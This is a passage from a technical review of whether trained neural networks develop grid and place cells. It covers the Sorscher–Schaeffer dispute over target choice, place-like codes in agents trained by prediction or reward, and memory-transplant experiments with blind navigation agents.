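Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They say Sorscher's group, in its reply, accused them of alleging hidden fine-tuning, when they had objected to the choice of target. By their account, the group also countered that it had shown softmax targets work at widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks of 4,096 units rather than 1,024, and had released code in which Gaussian targets produce lattices.

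Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, over widths from 8 to 20 cm, and again found that grid-like units depended heavily on the width. They also tested the new code, which did produce lattices from Gaussian targets, but the lattices were square, and the network was an LSTM followed by a layer with 50% dropout, much like Banino's. Lowering the dropout rate or changing the optimiser removed the lattices, but the networks tracked position as well as before. In the simpler recurrent networks of Sorscher's earlier work, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm and found no grid-like units beyond what filtered noise would give.

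They also challenged the theory's explanation of why hexagons form. When they replaced tanh with ReLU in networks trained on softmax targets, scores for 60-degree symmetry rose, but scores for 90-degree symmetry rose more. The same networks contained both hexagonal and square units. They trained the networks for 20 times as long as in Sorscher's work, so stopping too early can't explain the square units.

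The sweeps therefore support half of the reply. The theory predicts well where lattices will not appear, but predicts much less reliably where they will. This weakness is plausible because the theory finds the best solution to a simplified problem, in which the readout weights are always optimal and the units' rate maps are orthogonal, and ordinary training is not guaranteed to bring a full recurrent network to that solution.

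The two groups agree on more of the basic facts than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a network can learn to track its position without developing a hexagonal code, and both have shown that the shape of the target's fields strongly affects which pattern appears. Neither claims that these networks explain the sequence of scales in the brain. They still disagree about how reliably the favoured targets produce hexagonal codes and whether Gaussian targets are enough.

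Part of the dispute is about emphasis. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the highlights of *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, a 2022 journal version of the theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, credit path integration and non-negative firing but leave out the target. The objection is fair for the highlights, but the "In brief" statement beside them mentions centre-surround.

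Dorrell and Whittington, who reviewed the dispute in 2026, are not very concerned about the fine-tuning, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned that the theory depends on a target with centre-surround curves, although plain Gaussian curves fit real place cells better.

### What "emergent" can mean

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". The dispute distinguishes two possible meanings of this claim.

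Nobody built the hexagonal lattice into any of the networks described here. In Sorscher's account, the network produces it by turning a preference for one wavelength into a pattern of three crossing waves, and it takes some mathematics to see why.

The other meaning is that the lattice follows from the task, so any network that had to track its position would probably develop one. The sweeps are strong evidence against this. With a softmax target, the experimenter has already put the wavelength into the training signal and can estimate the lattice's scale before training starts. Schaeffer and colleagues also think it highly improbable that anyone would have predicted grid cells from path-integrating networks if neuroscientists had not already discovered them, because researchers chose the targets and other settings with grid cells in mind.

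That argument is about evidence and doesn't make the theory useless. A result that depends on certain conditions can still be instructive once those conditions are known, and Sorscher's group set out to identify them. But calling a code "emergent" is no longer very informative without specifying the target, the activation function, and any dropout or penalty. The term is even less informative for a new network trained with the old recipe, such as the one Fang and colleagues built in 2025.

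### Lattices without path integration

If the lattice comes from the target, a network should be able to develop one without tracking movement. Sorscher's single-layer network, which had no velocity signal and no memory, did develop one. Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues had obtained the same result in 2016 with a similar network. Schaeffer and colleagues use these cases to argue that the "unified theory" is a theory of the target and has little to do with path integration.

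The lattices in such networks still differ from those in the brain, where the cells of a module share one orientation. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models without path integration produce two groups of units, with one group's lattices rotated 30 degrees relative to the other's. When researchers train a recurrent network on the same centre-surround target and also require it to path integrate, the lattices align.

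Path integration therefore has a narrower role than the 2018 studies suggested. The target alone can produce hexagons, but something else must make all the units share one orientation, and the need to update position does this. Units whose patterns are shifted copies of one lattice allow a simple update that would not work if the copies were rotated.

### Constraints in place of simulated place cells

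Several groups have tried to derive grid cells without centre-surround place cells. One approach is to constrain distances. Let *g*(*x*) again be the pattern of activity at position *x*. For small steps, the constraint is

‖*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ = *s*‖Δ*x*‖

where *s* is a constant. Steps of equal length on the floor must change the activity by equal amounts, wherever the animal is and whichever way it moves. Mathematicians call this property conformal isometry. Xu and colleagues added it to a recurrent network with ordinary Gaussian place cells as its target, and lattices appeared. Without the constraint they did not, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite as independent support for their own result with Gaussian targets.

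Pettersen and colleagues also dropped the place cells and path integration. They required non-negative activity of constant overall strength, added a term for the units' summed activity, and penalised mismatches between distance on the floor and distance in the code. This penalty applied only to nearby positions, with a parameter *σ* setting what counts as near. Hexagonal units appeared, all at one scale. Dorrell and Whittington show that the hexagons arise for much the same reason as in Sorscher's theory. Waves much longer than *σ* barely change between nearby positions, so they do little to represent the distance between them. Very short waves make the code differ too much between neighbouring positions, so an intermediate wavelength is again best.

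This approach avoids the unrealistic place cells but only partly answers Schaeffer's complaint, because the researcher still chooses *σ*, which sets the scale of the lattice. Its units also show the 30-degree rotation, which disappears when the researchers add path integration.

Another approach starts from the update itself. Dorrell, Latham, Behrens and Whittington gave their 2022 paper on it the subtitle *Grid cells from minimal constraints*. They required that for every step Δ*x* there be a single matrix *W*(Δ*x*) with

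*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*) for all *x*

In other words, the same operation must update the code for a given step no matter where the animal starts. Waves satisfy this easily. In one dimension, for example,

cos(*k*(*x* + Δ*x*)) = cos(*k*Δ*x*) cos(*kx*) − sin(*k*Δ*x*) sin(*kx*)

and the multipliers cos(*k*Δ*x*) and sin(*k*Δ*x*) depend only on the step. From this requirement, the team proved that the code can contain only a small number of waves. They then searched for the non-negative, low-activity code of this kind that best distinguishes one position from another. The outcome depends on how the search measures "best".

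Suppose the measure keeps rewarding the network for moving two codes apart even when they are already easy to tell apart. The result is then place cells or a single module of grid cells. To get several modules, Dorrell and his co-authors used a penalty for each pair of positions that contains the factor

exp(−‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² / 2*σ*²)

This factor is close to 1 when two positions have nearly the same code and falls towards zero once the codes are farther apart than *σ*, which is a distance between activity patterns, not a distance on the floor. Separating pairs that are already distinct gains nothing more, so training concentrates on pairs that are easy to confuse, including positions one lattice repeat apart, which a second module can separate.

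In 2023 two of the critics, Schaeffer and Khona, and their co-authors trained a recurrent network without a supervised target. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the training required path integration, non-negative activity of constant strength and conformal isometry. It also limited the network's capacity with a penalty on activity and used Dorrell's measure to keep positions distinct. The network developed several modules, each with aligned lattices. Dorrell and Whittington know of no other model besides their own in which several such modules are the best solution without being built in.

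Trained networks can match the brain's rate maps, but none is known to update its position the way continuous attractor models do. In those models, cells that combine a lattice with a preferred heading shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves, and recordings of rodent neurons suggest connections of this kind. In standard recurrent networks, researchers have found that units with band-shaped fields track position, and that the networks can path integrate without their grid-like units. Chu and colleagues explain that these networks split movement over the floor into separate one-dimensional problems, solve each with a set of band-like units, and then combine the bands to form the lattice.

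### The best code for path integration

Dorrell and Whittington reject the common view among theorists that grid cells are the most efficient way to represent space. When the only requirement is to represent position well with non-negative activity, the natural versions of the problem lead to place cells, each with one or several fields. Sengupta and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an unlimited number of neurons.

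A grid module is flawed as a code for position alone, because places that cannot be distinguished from one cell's firing cannot be distinguished from any other cell's firing in the module either. Rotating or stretching the lattices of individual cells, or abandoning the lattice, would usually give a more informative code but make path integration harder. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration, provided the brain reads out position nonlinearly, which it must do to use combinations of modules.

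The training sweeps by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that path integration is not sufficient for a grid code. This is compatible with Dorrell and Whittington's claim that path integration is necessary for the aligned modules found in the brain, and that it produces them when combined with limits on neural activity and a requirement that different positions have distinct representations. Their statement that suitably constrained networks "robustly learn grid cells" is somewhat too strong, since they concede that nobody has yet identified which constraints a standard recurrent network needs. Only two models support the case for several modules, and one of them is their own.

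## Place-like codes in agents trained by reward or prediction

Most of the networks in the dispute over grid cells were trained to output either their position or the activity of simulated place cells. Other researchers have instead trained networks to predict the next observation, or agents to earn reward, and then recorded the units in much the same way. Many of these units were place-like. What we can conclude about learning from such a result depends on how much spatial structure the researchers had already built into the inputs, the network or the actions.

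### Why prediction can make nearby places alike

In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) studied a colour-prediction task in corridors of many lengths. In a corridor with five locations in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each location has a different wall colour. A network receives the current colour as a list of five numbers, with a 1 for that colour and 0 for the others, so the inputs for locations 1 and 2 are no more alike than those for locations 1 and 5. The network also receives a move, such as "two to the right" or "stay", and has to output the colour at the new location. It is not given the order of the colours.

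The colours that the network may have to output depend on where it starts and how far it can move:

| Current location | Possible outputs, moves of up to one step | Possible outputs, moves of up to two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

With moves of up to two steps, location 1 shares three possible outputs with location 2, three with location 3, two with location 4 and one with location 5. The weights that turn hidden activity into a given colour are the same wherever the agent starts. If locations 1 and 2 produce similar hidden activity, one adjustment to those weights can improve the predictions from both, whereas if their activity is unrelated, the network has to learn each prediction separately. Training therefore tends to make the hidden activity for neighbouring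 locations more similar. This effect is weaker with moves of only one step, because location 1 then shares no outputs with 4 or 5, so nothing directly makes its activity more similar to that of 4 than to that of 5.

The network could predict accurately without learning the order of the locations. There are 19 valid combinations of a location and a move of up to two steps, and a large enough network could memorise them all. A simpler solution is to give each location a number that rises along the corridor, give each move a number from −2 to 2, and add the two. Ratzon and Barak found that deep networks without nonlinear activation functions learned this solution, and their last hidden layer arranged the locations in order. But this happened reliably only when the longest move grew in proportion to the length of the corridor. With short moves, the networks predicted just as well but their hidden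 activity stayed disordered, so accurate prediction alone does not prove that a network has learned a map.

The colours in this example do not resemble one another, but in most rooms nearby places look alike. Ratzon and Barak tested a version in which the view changed smoothly within each of four rooms and abruptly between rooms. Networks trained on short moves reproduced only the similarity between views, while those trained on longer moves represented the four rooms as one continuous line.

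Reward can have a related effect. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching location 5, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The Q-values for moving right from locations 1 to 4 are then 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Neighbouring locations need similar outputs, so similar hidden activity is useful. But this similarity depends on value, which doesn't always match distance. If the reward is at location 3, locations 2 and 4 are equally valuable and differ only in which action is best.

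### Predicting wall colours in a T-shaped maze

In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) trained an LSTM with 380 units in a simulated maze. A central stem split into a left and a right arm, and each arm led back to the start. The walls had random but fixed colours. The network received the colours from four sensors and a tone halfway up the stem, but it received no information about its location or movement. In the first stage of training, a program moved the agent around one loop or the other, and the network learned to predict the next colours. A low tone signalled a left turn and a high tone a right turn, so the network had to remember the tone to predict the colours after the turn.

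In the second stage, the tone also indicated which arm held the reward. The agent now chose its direction at the top of the stem and at two later points, and it had to remember the tone for up to 18 steps. Jude and Hennig trained the network on Q-values while continuing to train it on colour prediction.

After the first stage, the units generally had well-separated place fields that together covered the maze. Reward then made the fields of 50 units (13%) drift towards the reward locations, as the fields of some hippocampal cells do in rats. After training, 163 of the 380 units had a field at the start of the maze, and 59.5% of those fired there only in connection with one particular arm. Jude and Hennig compare these arm-specific units with place cells that encode where a rat intends to go. But the tone that sets the destination comes later in the run, so the units may instead reflect the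 arm the agent has just come back from.

Place and time are hard to separate in this maze. The agent ran the same two loops at a steady pace, so a unit that counted steps would appear to have a place field. When Jude and Hennig removed the wall colours, the network could not learn the reward task by counting steps. This is some evidence against step counting, but it does not rule out step-counting units in the network that had the colours.

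The same problem affects their most striking result. They stopped the agent at the top of the stem and used a decoder to infer its location from the LSTM's activity. Although the agent stood still, the decoded location kept moving down the arm that the tone had indicated. After reward training, the decoded location also jumped to the other arm and back. Rats pausing at a junction show similar sweeps of hippocampal activity, which many researchers link to weighing options. But the network had never been stopped during prediction training, so one would expect it to keep running through the usual sequence. The jump to the other arm is harder to explain this way. It appeared only when training combined reward with prediction, never with Q-learning alone. Jude and Hennig did not test whether altering the sweep would change the agent's turn.

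Prediction made the task easier to learn. Agents trained on Q-values alone also performed perfectly in the end, but they needed more than twice as many trips through the maze.

Later work has found spatial tuning in other networks trained to predict. In *Automated mapping of virtual environments with visual predictive coding* (2023), each of a network's 128 latent units was active in its own region of a virtual environment, and together the regions covered all of it. The network also held more spatial information than an autoencoder, which learns only to reproduce its current input, so the similarity between nearby views cannot fully explain that information. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes some units with spatial tuning in a maze and others whose activity peaked at particular transitions along a path. The paper does not treat either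 kind as a direct counterpart of neurons.

### How the task and the actions set the reference frame

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space*, trained an agent by reward alone, using a network with no memory. The network passed a 240-degree camera image through several convolutional layers and then a layer of 50 units, from which it computed the Q-values. The agent moved around a square room 2.75 m wide with a different colour on each wall.

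The agent had two tasks. In guidance, the goal was unmarked and always in the same place, so the agent had to use the walls to find it. In aiming, a red cylinder marked the goal, and the researchers moved it every ten trials. The agent also had two sets of actions. With allocentric actions, it could move in, or turn to face, any of six fixed compass directions. With egocentric actions, it could only go forward or turn 60 degrees left or right. When both sets were available, the agent came to prefer allocentric actions for guidance and egocentric ones for aiming.

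Vijayabaskaran and Cheng then allowed only one set at a time and recorded the 50 units with the agent facing each of six directions. They counted a unit as place-like if it had a single field that stayed in the same place whichever way the agent faced. An egocentric vector unit had a field at a fixed distance and direction from the agent, so it might respond when the cylinder was just ahead on the left.

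| Task | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (fixed, unmarked goal) | Place-like units | No place-like units |
| Aiming (visible, moving goal) | Few place-like units, and far fewer vector units than with egocentric actions | Mostly egocentric vector units |

The corridor helps explain the top row. Suppose the reward is at location 5 and the agent can face either way. At location 3, "move right" is the best action whichever way the agent faces, so the network needs the same Q-values for two quite different views. A unit that responds to location 3 in both views meets this need. If the actions are instead "go forward" and "turn round", the best choice depends on the view, and a unit that merged the views would lose information the agent needs. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng argue more generally that in guidance, the ideal Q-values depend on the action and the location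 but not on the heading.

The room was small and had four differently coloured walls, so nearby places looked alike and the network could identify a location from a single image. Its place-like units therefore recognise places by sight and do not track movement. The walls cannot explain why these units appeared with only one of the two sets of actions in the guidance task, because the camera images came from the same room in both cases. This comparison is the clearest evidence that reward training can produce place-like units but does not always do so. With egocentric actions, the agent learned guidance about equally fast without place-like units, although it then coped less well with starting points it had not met in training, especially in larger rooms.

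Reward also affected where the fields were. They covered the room but clustered around the goal. Increasing dropout, up to 50%, produced more place-like units. In the guidance agent with allocentric actions, adding noise to these units did more damage than adding it to other units.

### A maze agent with a built-in sequence

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, wanted an environment in which views would be less informative. They used a maze of 19 × 19 tiles, with identically textured walls scattered over 15% of the tiles and an invisible reward in one corner. The agent started each episode at a random place and received a first-person image.

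A vision network, trained beforehand and then fixed, processed the image. A trainable layer reduced the result to 16 features and silenced all but the strongest signals, so that only about 2.5% of the features were active on average. Each feature fed its own chain of 71 units, which Lin and colleagues connected by hand and did not train. The chain follows the rule

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *S x*ₜ + *J u*ₜ

where *u*ₜ is the strength of the feature at time *t*, *J* switches on the first eight units of the chain, and *S* moves all activity one unit along at every step. If the agent comes across a landmark that triggers the feature, a block of eight active units travels down the chain and records how long ago that was. Two trained layers read all 16 chains. From these, an actor chose the next action and a critic estimated future reward, an arrangement known as actor-critic learning.

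The chain units developed place fields, which were broader for units farther along the chain. Lin and colleagues compared each layer's activity patterns at pairs of locations and found that similarity fell with distance, most clearly in the first trained layer after the chains. When they moved the reward to another corner and trained the agent further, many fields shifted, which resembles remapping in the hippocampus. Some of the old code remained, since the trained agent's patterns from before the move were closer to its patterns after the move than to those of the untrained agent.

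Much of this follows from the design. Consecutive steps share seven of a block's eight active units, so moments close together in time get similar codes before any learning. A unit 20 places down a chain fires 20 steps after a landmark, and once the agent has settled into regular routes, it is usually in one particular area by then. A new reward changes the routes and therefore the fields. Learning determined the routes and the features, and the features came to respond at increasingly distinct sets of locations. Lin and colleagues accept that the chains are an assumption, but argue that this assumption does not dictate which spatial code will appear.

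For comparison, the team gave an LSTM of similar size the same sparse features. The LSTM agent reached the goal in 56% of episodes, compared with 86% for the agent with the chains. Without the step that silenced weak signals, the LSTM agent succeeded in 93% of episodes and the agent with the chains in 71%. The units of that LSTM agent did not have localised fields, so reward training was enough to teach an agent the maze without giving it recognisable place-like units.

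All the actions in this maze were egocentric, such as going forward while turning left. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found no place-like units in their guidance task with egocentric actions, but their test was stricter, requiring a field to stay in place across six headings. The rate maps in the maze study do not separate headings. On a regular route the agent nearly always passes a given spot facing the same way, so some of its place-like units might fail the stricter test.

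### Transformers that build a layout from a record of moves

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a three-layer transformer, a type of network that keeps a list of past inputs instead of updating a single hidden state. In each layer, every item on the list draws information from earlier items, a process called attention. Each item except the last recorded one move: the old location, the action, the new location and any reward. The last item was the current location, and the network had to output the best action from there.

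The paper calls the result in-context reinforcement learning because the network improves at test time as the list grows, while its weights stay fixed. Fang and Rajan trained the network by supervised learning, giving it the best action for each situation across many small environments, so reward did not shape its weights directly.

Each environment in one set was a 5 × 5 grid of squares with a hidden reward. Each square had its own vector of ten numbers, which changed between environments. When the list held a single move, the network's activity for the different squares showed no spatial order. With 250 moves, the activity formed a recognisable grid, and a given square produced similar activity in environments where its input vector was quite different. Removing the rewards from the list made little difference. By the second layer, a linear decoder could read out the current square to within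 about one square, as well as the direction of the goal.

Fang and Rajan suggest that the network works out the coordinates of both squares, computes the angle between them and moves that way, which is a form of vector-based navigation. In support, they report that when they cut off attention to selected items in the second layer, the network's choices got worse if it lost the items near its current location or the goal, but not if it lost those in between, which it would have needed to plan a route square by square. The network also took the shortest path in over 60% of tests in which the list showed only a roundabout one, compared with 2% expected by chance.

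The other environments were tree-shaped mazes with up to 127 locations. Here the activity separated the main branches but did not clearly distinguish exact locations. The agent needs little more than this for the task, because in the full maze, going back towards the root is the best action everywhere except at the six junctions that lead to the reward. The network appears to mark the remembered moves that lie on the path to the reward and to go back by default.

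The grid result is less surprising than it looks because Fang and Rajan gave nearby squares similar input vectors and used the same 5 × 5 layout for every grid. Training could therefore store the layout in the weights, and the model would only have to match vectors to squares at test time. They repeated some analyses with unrelated input vectors, but only in the tree mazes, where the branching pattern still appeared, though less clearly. They analysed the joint activity of each layer, not the rate maps of single units, so the transformer may or may not contain place-like units.

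### Hexagonal units from prediction but not from reward

None of these studies reports hexagonal units in an agent trained by reward alone. This is weak evidence that reward cannot produce them, since none of the studies set out to find them. Jude and Hennig's maze consisted of narrow paths, which could not reveal a two-dimensional lattice. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng had no category for a lattice, so they would probably have labelled a grid-like unit "other". Their agent also moved between the points of a hexagonal grid, which would have made any hexagonal unit suspect. Lin and colleagues measured how localised and informative the fields were, but not their gridness.

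Training on prediction has produced some place-like codes. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units on a simulated walk around a square arena. The network received a partly masked observation, its speed and its change of heading, and had to predict the next complete observation. Half of the units received no outside input. The researchers added noise and made every unit either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, following Dale's law, which most models of the brain assume neurons obey.

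After training, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like. Without Dale's law, only three units were grid-like. Heavily masking the observations also removed the grid-like patterns, while place-like units appeared under nearly all settings.

The evidence for grid-like units is weaker than for place-like units. Grid-like units make up under 3% of the network at a gridness threshold of 0.3, which is lower than the 0.37 Banino and colleagues needed to exclude most irregular maps. Across ten random seeds, the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute some of this variation to the gridness score. They also report that the two kinds of unit coexist across 1,000 training configurations, but they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for that sweep.

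Their network had no place cells to copy, which avoids the main objection to the 2018 studies. But the researchers generated its observations so that nearby locations would give similar ones. They also chose how quickly that similarity fades with distance, and this choice could influence the lattice much as the choice of width for the simulated place fields did in the earlier networks.

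## Memory transplants and map decoding in agents without vision

Most of the agents with place-like units had inputs in which nearby places looked alike, so some of the spatial structure came from outside the network. Wijmans and colleagues removed that source in their 2023 study by training agents without a camera. They took an agent's memory at the end of a journey and tested whether another agent could use it to find a shorter route, and whether a decoder could recover the floor plan from it. They did not look for place fields. Wijmans had already reported the transplant and decoding findings in his 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation*.

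### What a blind agent receives

At every step, the blind agent receives its position and heading relative to the start, along with the goal's coordinates in the same system. If the goal is 8 m ahead of the start and 3 m to the right, and the agent is now 5 m ahead and 3 m to the right, subtracting the positions shows that the goal is 3 m further on. The agent therefore does not need path integration, and it can find the straight line to the goal without a grid code. However, it has no information about the walls in between, and can discover one only by trying to move forward and ending up somewhere other than expected.

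The agent can move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. A journey succeeds if the agent stops within 0.2 m of the goal. Its movements and sensors have no noise. It also receives its distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m, because without this input the agents did not reliably learn when to stop.

Wijmans and colleagues convert each of these four inputs and the previous action into 32 numbers, and feed the resulting 160 numbers into an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each layer has both an *h* and a *c*, so the memory has 3 × 512 × 2 = 3,072 numbers. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a probability for each action, and no part of the design is specific to maps.

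The reward at each step is

*r*ₜ = 2.5 × success, if the agent stops

*r*ₜ = −Δ*d* − 0.001, otherwise

where Δ*d* is the change in the agent's distance to the goal along the shortest walkable route. A forward step along that route earns 0.25 − 0.001 = 0.249, and a turn on the spot costs 0.001. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall and the way round is 10 m long. Walking away from the goal towards the door then earns a reward, while pushing against the wall does not. The program that calculates the reward uses the true layout, so training gives the agent a good deal of indirect information about how buildings are arranged. The reward is absent during testing.

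The researchers trained the agents for about two billion steps in 483 scanned interiors, then tested them on 1,008 journeys in 18 new buildings. The shortest route for each journey was 1.2 to 30 m long and at least 1.1 times the straight-line distance, so the agents could not reach any goal by walking straight to it.

### Success and path length

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that walks directly to the goal from one that wanders through every room first. Researchers therefore also report success weighted by path length, or SPL. For one journey it is

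SPL = *S* × *d* / max(*d*, *l*)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *d* is the length of the shortest possible route and *l* is the length the agent travelled. If the shortest route is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m, it scores 10/16 = 0.625. If it stops in the wrong place, it scores zero. Dividing by the larger of the two lengths keeps the score from exceeding 1, which could otherwise happen because an agent may stop slightly short of the goal. The formula printed in the paper has "min" instead of "max". This must be a misprint, since it would give the 16 m journey a score of 10/10 = 1, and the same perfect score to any successful agent however far it strayed.

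The blind agents reached the goal on 95.1% of the test journeys, with an average SPL of 62.9%. Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a wall-following algorithm, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets. The algorithm's SPL was 46%, even though the researchers gave it the direction to turn at the wall, which a newcomer to the building would not know.

The trained agents follow walls too, but they must be doing something more. Houses have a lot in common, so an agent that has practised in hundreds of them may have learned where openings tend to be, which wouldn't require a map of the building.

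An agent's weights can also hold the layout of a single building. In a separate experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained each agent in one building and gave it its position in coordinates fixed to that building. These agents took nearly the shortest path, with an SPL of 99% during training, averaged over three buildings, and did not follow walls. The agents trained in many buildings cannot have stored a test building's layout in their weights, so any information they have about its walls must be in the hidden state.

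### Collisions and long memories

To learn where the walls are, an agent must at least register when it hits one. The linear decoder described earlier shows that the blind agents do, and that ten numbers from their memory are almost enough to detect a collision. Wijmans and colleagues found these ten by retraining the decoder with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then keeping the numbers with the largest weights. When they plotted the ten numbers in two dimensions, they found one cluster of collisions, one of forward steps without a collision, and two of turns.

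A collision is fairly easy to detect from the last action and the change in position. The result shows that the agents detect collisions, which they would need to do to build a map, but not that they remember where the collisions happened.

The next experiment tested how far back the memory goes. At each step, the researchers emptied the LSTM's memory, ran the network through only the last *k* observations, and let it choose an action. With *k* = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as *k* grew, leveling off at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum length of a journey. Agents travel an average of 89 m in 1,000 steps.

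This test puts the network in an unusual situation, because it has to treat the middle of a journey as the beginning. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These did better than the first agents had done at the same length, but even with 256 steps of memory, the longest the team could feasibly train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory. Information from hundreds of steps ago helps, then, but it could be quite simple. For example, an agent following the wall of a large obstacle may need to remember the single position where it first hit the wall, perhaps several hundred steps earlier, so that it doesn't go round in circles.

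### The transplant

The memory transplant tests what the stored information is good for. It works as follows:

1. The first agent travels from a start *S* to a goal *T* in a building that is new to it.
2. The researchers copy its final memory, all 3,072 numbers.
3. They place a second agent at *S*, facing the way the first agent was facing when it arrived at *T*, and load the copied memory into it in place of an empty one.
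4. The second agent travels from *S* to *T*, using the same coordinates as the first.

The second agent starts with the first agent's final memory, so its (*h*₀, *c*₀) equals the first agent's (*h*_T, *c*_T). The two agents have the same design, inputs and reward but separate weights. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent by reinforcement learning on journeys that began with an inherited memory, so it could learn to use such memories. No training signal passed back to the first agent, so it was not trained to store anything for the second agent's benefit.

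The second agent reached an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, but this 22-point difference overstates what the memory contributed. In two control experiments, the second agent started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network, with random weights, that the researchers had moved along the trained agent's path. The researchers trained a separate second agent for each condition. Both controls reached about 72%, 13 points less than the agent that started with the trained agent's memory.

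| Agent | Memory at the start | SPL from *S* to *T* |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Empty | 62.9% |
| Second agent | Empty | About 72% |
| Second agent | From an untrained network on the same path | About 72% |
| Second agent | From the trained first agent | 85.0% |

The second agent with an empty memory has no information about the building, so it is odd that it beats the first agent by about nine points. The choice of journeys explains about three of those points. When the first agent failed to reach the goal, there was no final memory to transplant, so the researchers dropped that journey from the second agent's test, which removed 50 of the 1,008 journeys. Failures score zero, so leaving them out raises the first agent's average from 62.9% to about 66% (62.9/0.951).

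The second agent's starting heading may explain some of the other six points. The first agent's compass reads zero at the start of every journey, while the second agent's reads the direction the first was facing when it arrived. If the goal lies due north and the first agent arrived facing west, the route probably approaches the goal from the east, which the second agent could use even with an empty memory. Wijmans and colleagues treat the two agents as starting with identical information. They point out elsewhere that the final heading does not tell the second agent which way to set off, but they do not test whether it helps with the last part of the route, so the six points remain unexplained.

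None of this affects the 13 points, because all the second agents had the same journeys and headings. The trained memory also raised the success rate by four points. The untrained network had followed the same path, so recording the path in an LSTM was not enough to produce these gains. Training had changed what the network kept, or at least how easily another network could read it.

Wijmans and colleagues also ran the second agent from *T* back to *S*, and it did equally well within the margin of error. This is evidence against the simplest alternative to a map, a stored sequence of actions, because the agent would have to reverse the order of the turns and swap left and right to get back. The result does not rule out a remembered path, since a stored list of positions along the route would work in both directions.

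The team's comparison with sighted agents is less convincing. The best known agents with a colour camera and a depth sensor had an SPL of 84% on this task, about the same as the second agent. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. But the sighted agents were entering each building for the first time, while the second agent benefited from a completed journey and was tested only where that journey had succeeded.

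A transplant also cannot prove that the first agent used the information stored in its memory. The second agent is in effect a decoder that outputs a route instead of a picture, so its success proves only that the memory contains information a network can learn to navigate with. It seems likely that the first agent used at least some of this information, since training made the memory more useful and rewarded only that agent's own navigation. But proving this would require changing the first agent's memory mid-journey and observing where it went.

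### Shortcuts through unvisited space

A second agent could save distance by following the first agent's path without the detours, or by cutting across floor that the first agent never touched. A shortcut across new floor would be better evidence of a map, because a record of the first agent's path would not contain it.

Detours, which the paper calls excursions, are stretches of a path that roughly form a loop. Wijmans and colleagues marked them by hand in 216 journeys and found at least one in 62% of the journeys. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m.

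To measure how two paths differ, they used

*D*(*A*, *B*) = average, over the points of path *A*, of the walking distance to the nearest point of path *B*

The order of the two paths in *D* matters. Suppose the first agent walks 4 m into a dead end and back out, and the second agent walks straight past the entrance. Every point on the new path is also on the old one, so *D*(new, old) is zero. The points inside the dead end are up to 4 m from the new path, so *D*(old, new) is large. The difference *D*(old, new) − *D*(new, old) therefore measures how much of the first agent's path the second agent has left out.

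With the trained memory, this difference was 0.52 m on the way to the goal and 0.51 m on the way back. With an empty memory it was 0.21 m in both directions, and with the untrained network's memory it was 0.23 m and 0.25 m. The inherited memory helps the second agent avoid the first one's detours.

The relevant quantity for shortcuts is *D*(new, old), the distance of the new path from the old one. Wijmans and colleagues calculated it for journeys on which the first agent had done worse than average, since a nearly perfect path leaves little to improve. The second agent was on average 0.32 m from the old path on the way to the goal and 0.55 m on the way back. In one example, it crossed a room diagonally where the first agent had followed two walls.

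These averages are small, since 0.32 m is little more than one forward step (0.25 m). They could reflect a few large shortcuts between long stretches where the paths coincide, or many small deviations. A more serious problem is that the paper gives this distance only for the second agent with the trained memory. One with an empty memory would also leave the old path, because it would be finding its own way. The distance does show that the second agent doesn't retrace the first one's steps, and its high SPL shows that its new routes are mostly good. Together, these results make it likely that the second agent can judge which unvisited floor is free. This ability may lie partly in its own weights, though, because it trained in the same 483 interiors and could have learned that the middle of a room is usually empty.

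In a harder version of the test, Wijmans and colleagues also took away the second agent's position and heading readings. It had only the inherited memory and its own previous actions, so it had to do path integration and allow for any collisions. To train it, they had to add a reward for turning towards the shortest route. The agent often succeeded when the goal was within 5 m, but performed worse on longer journeys. The return trip was easier because the agent could begin by turning round and walking forward.

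### Decoding the floor plan

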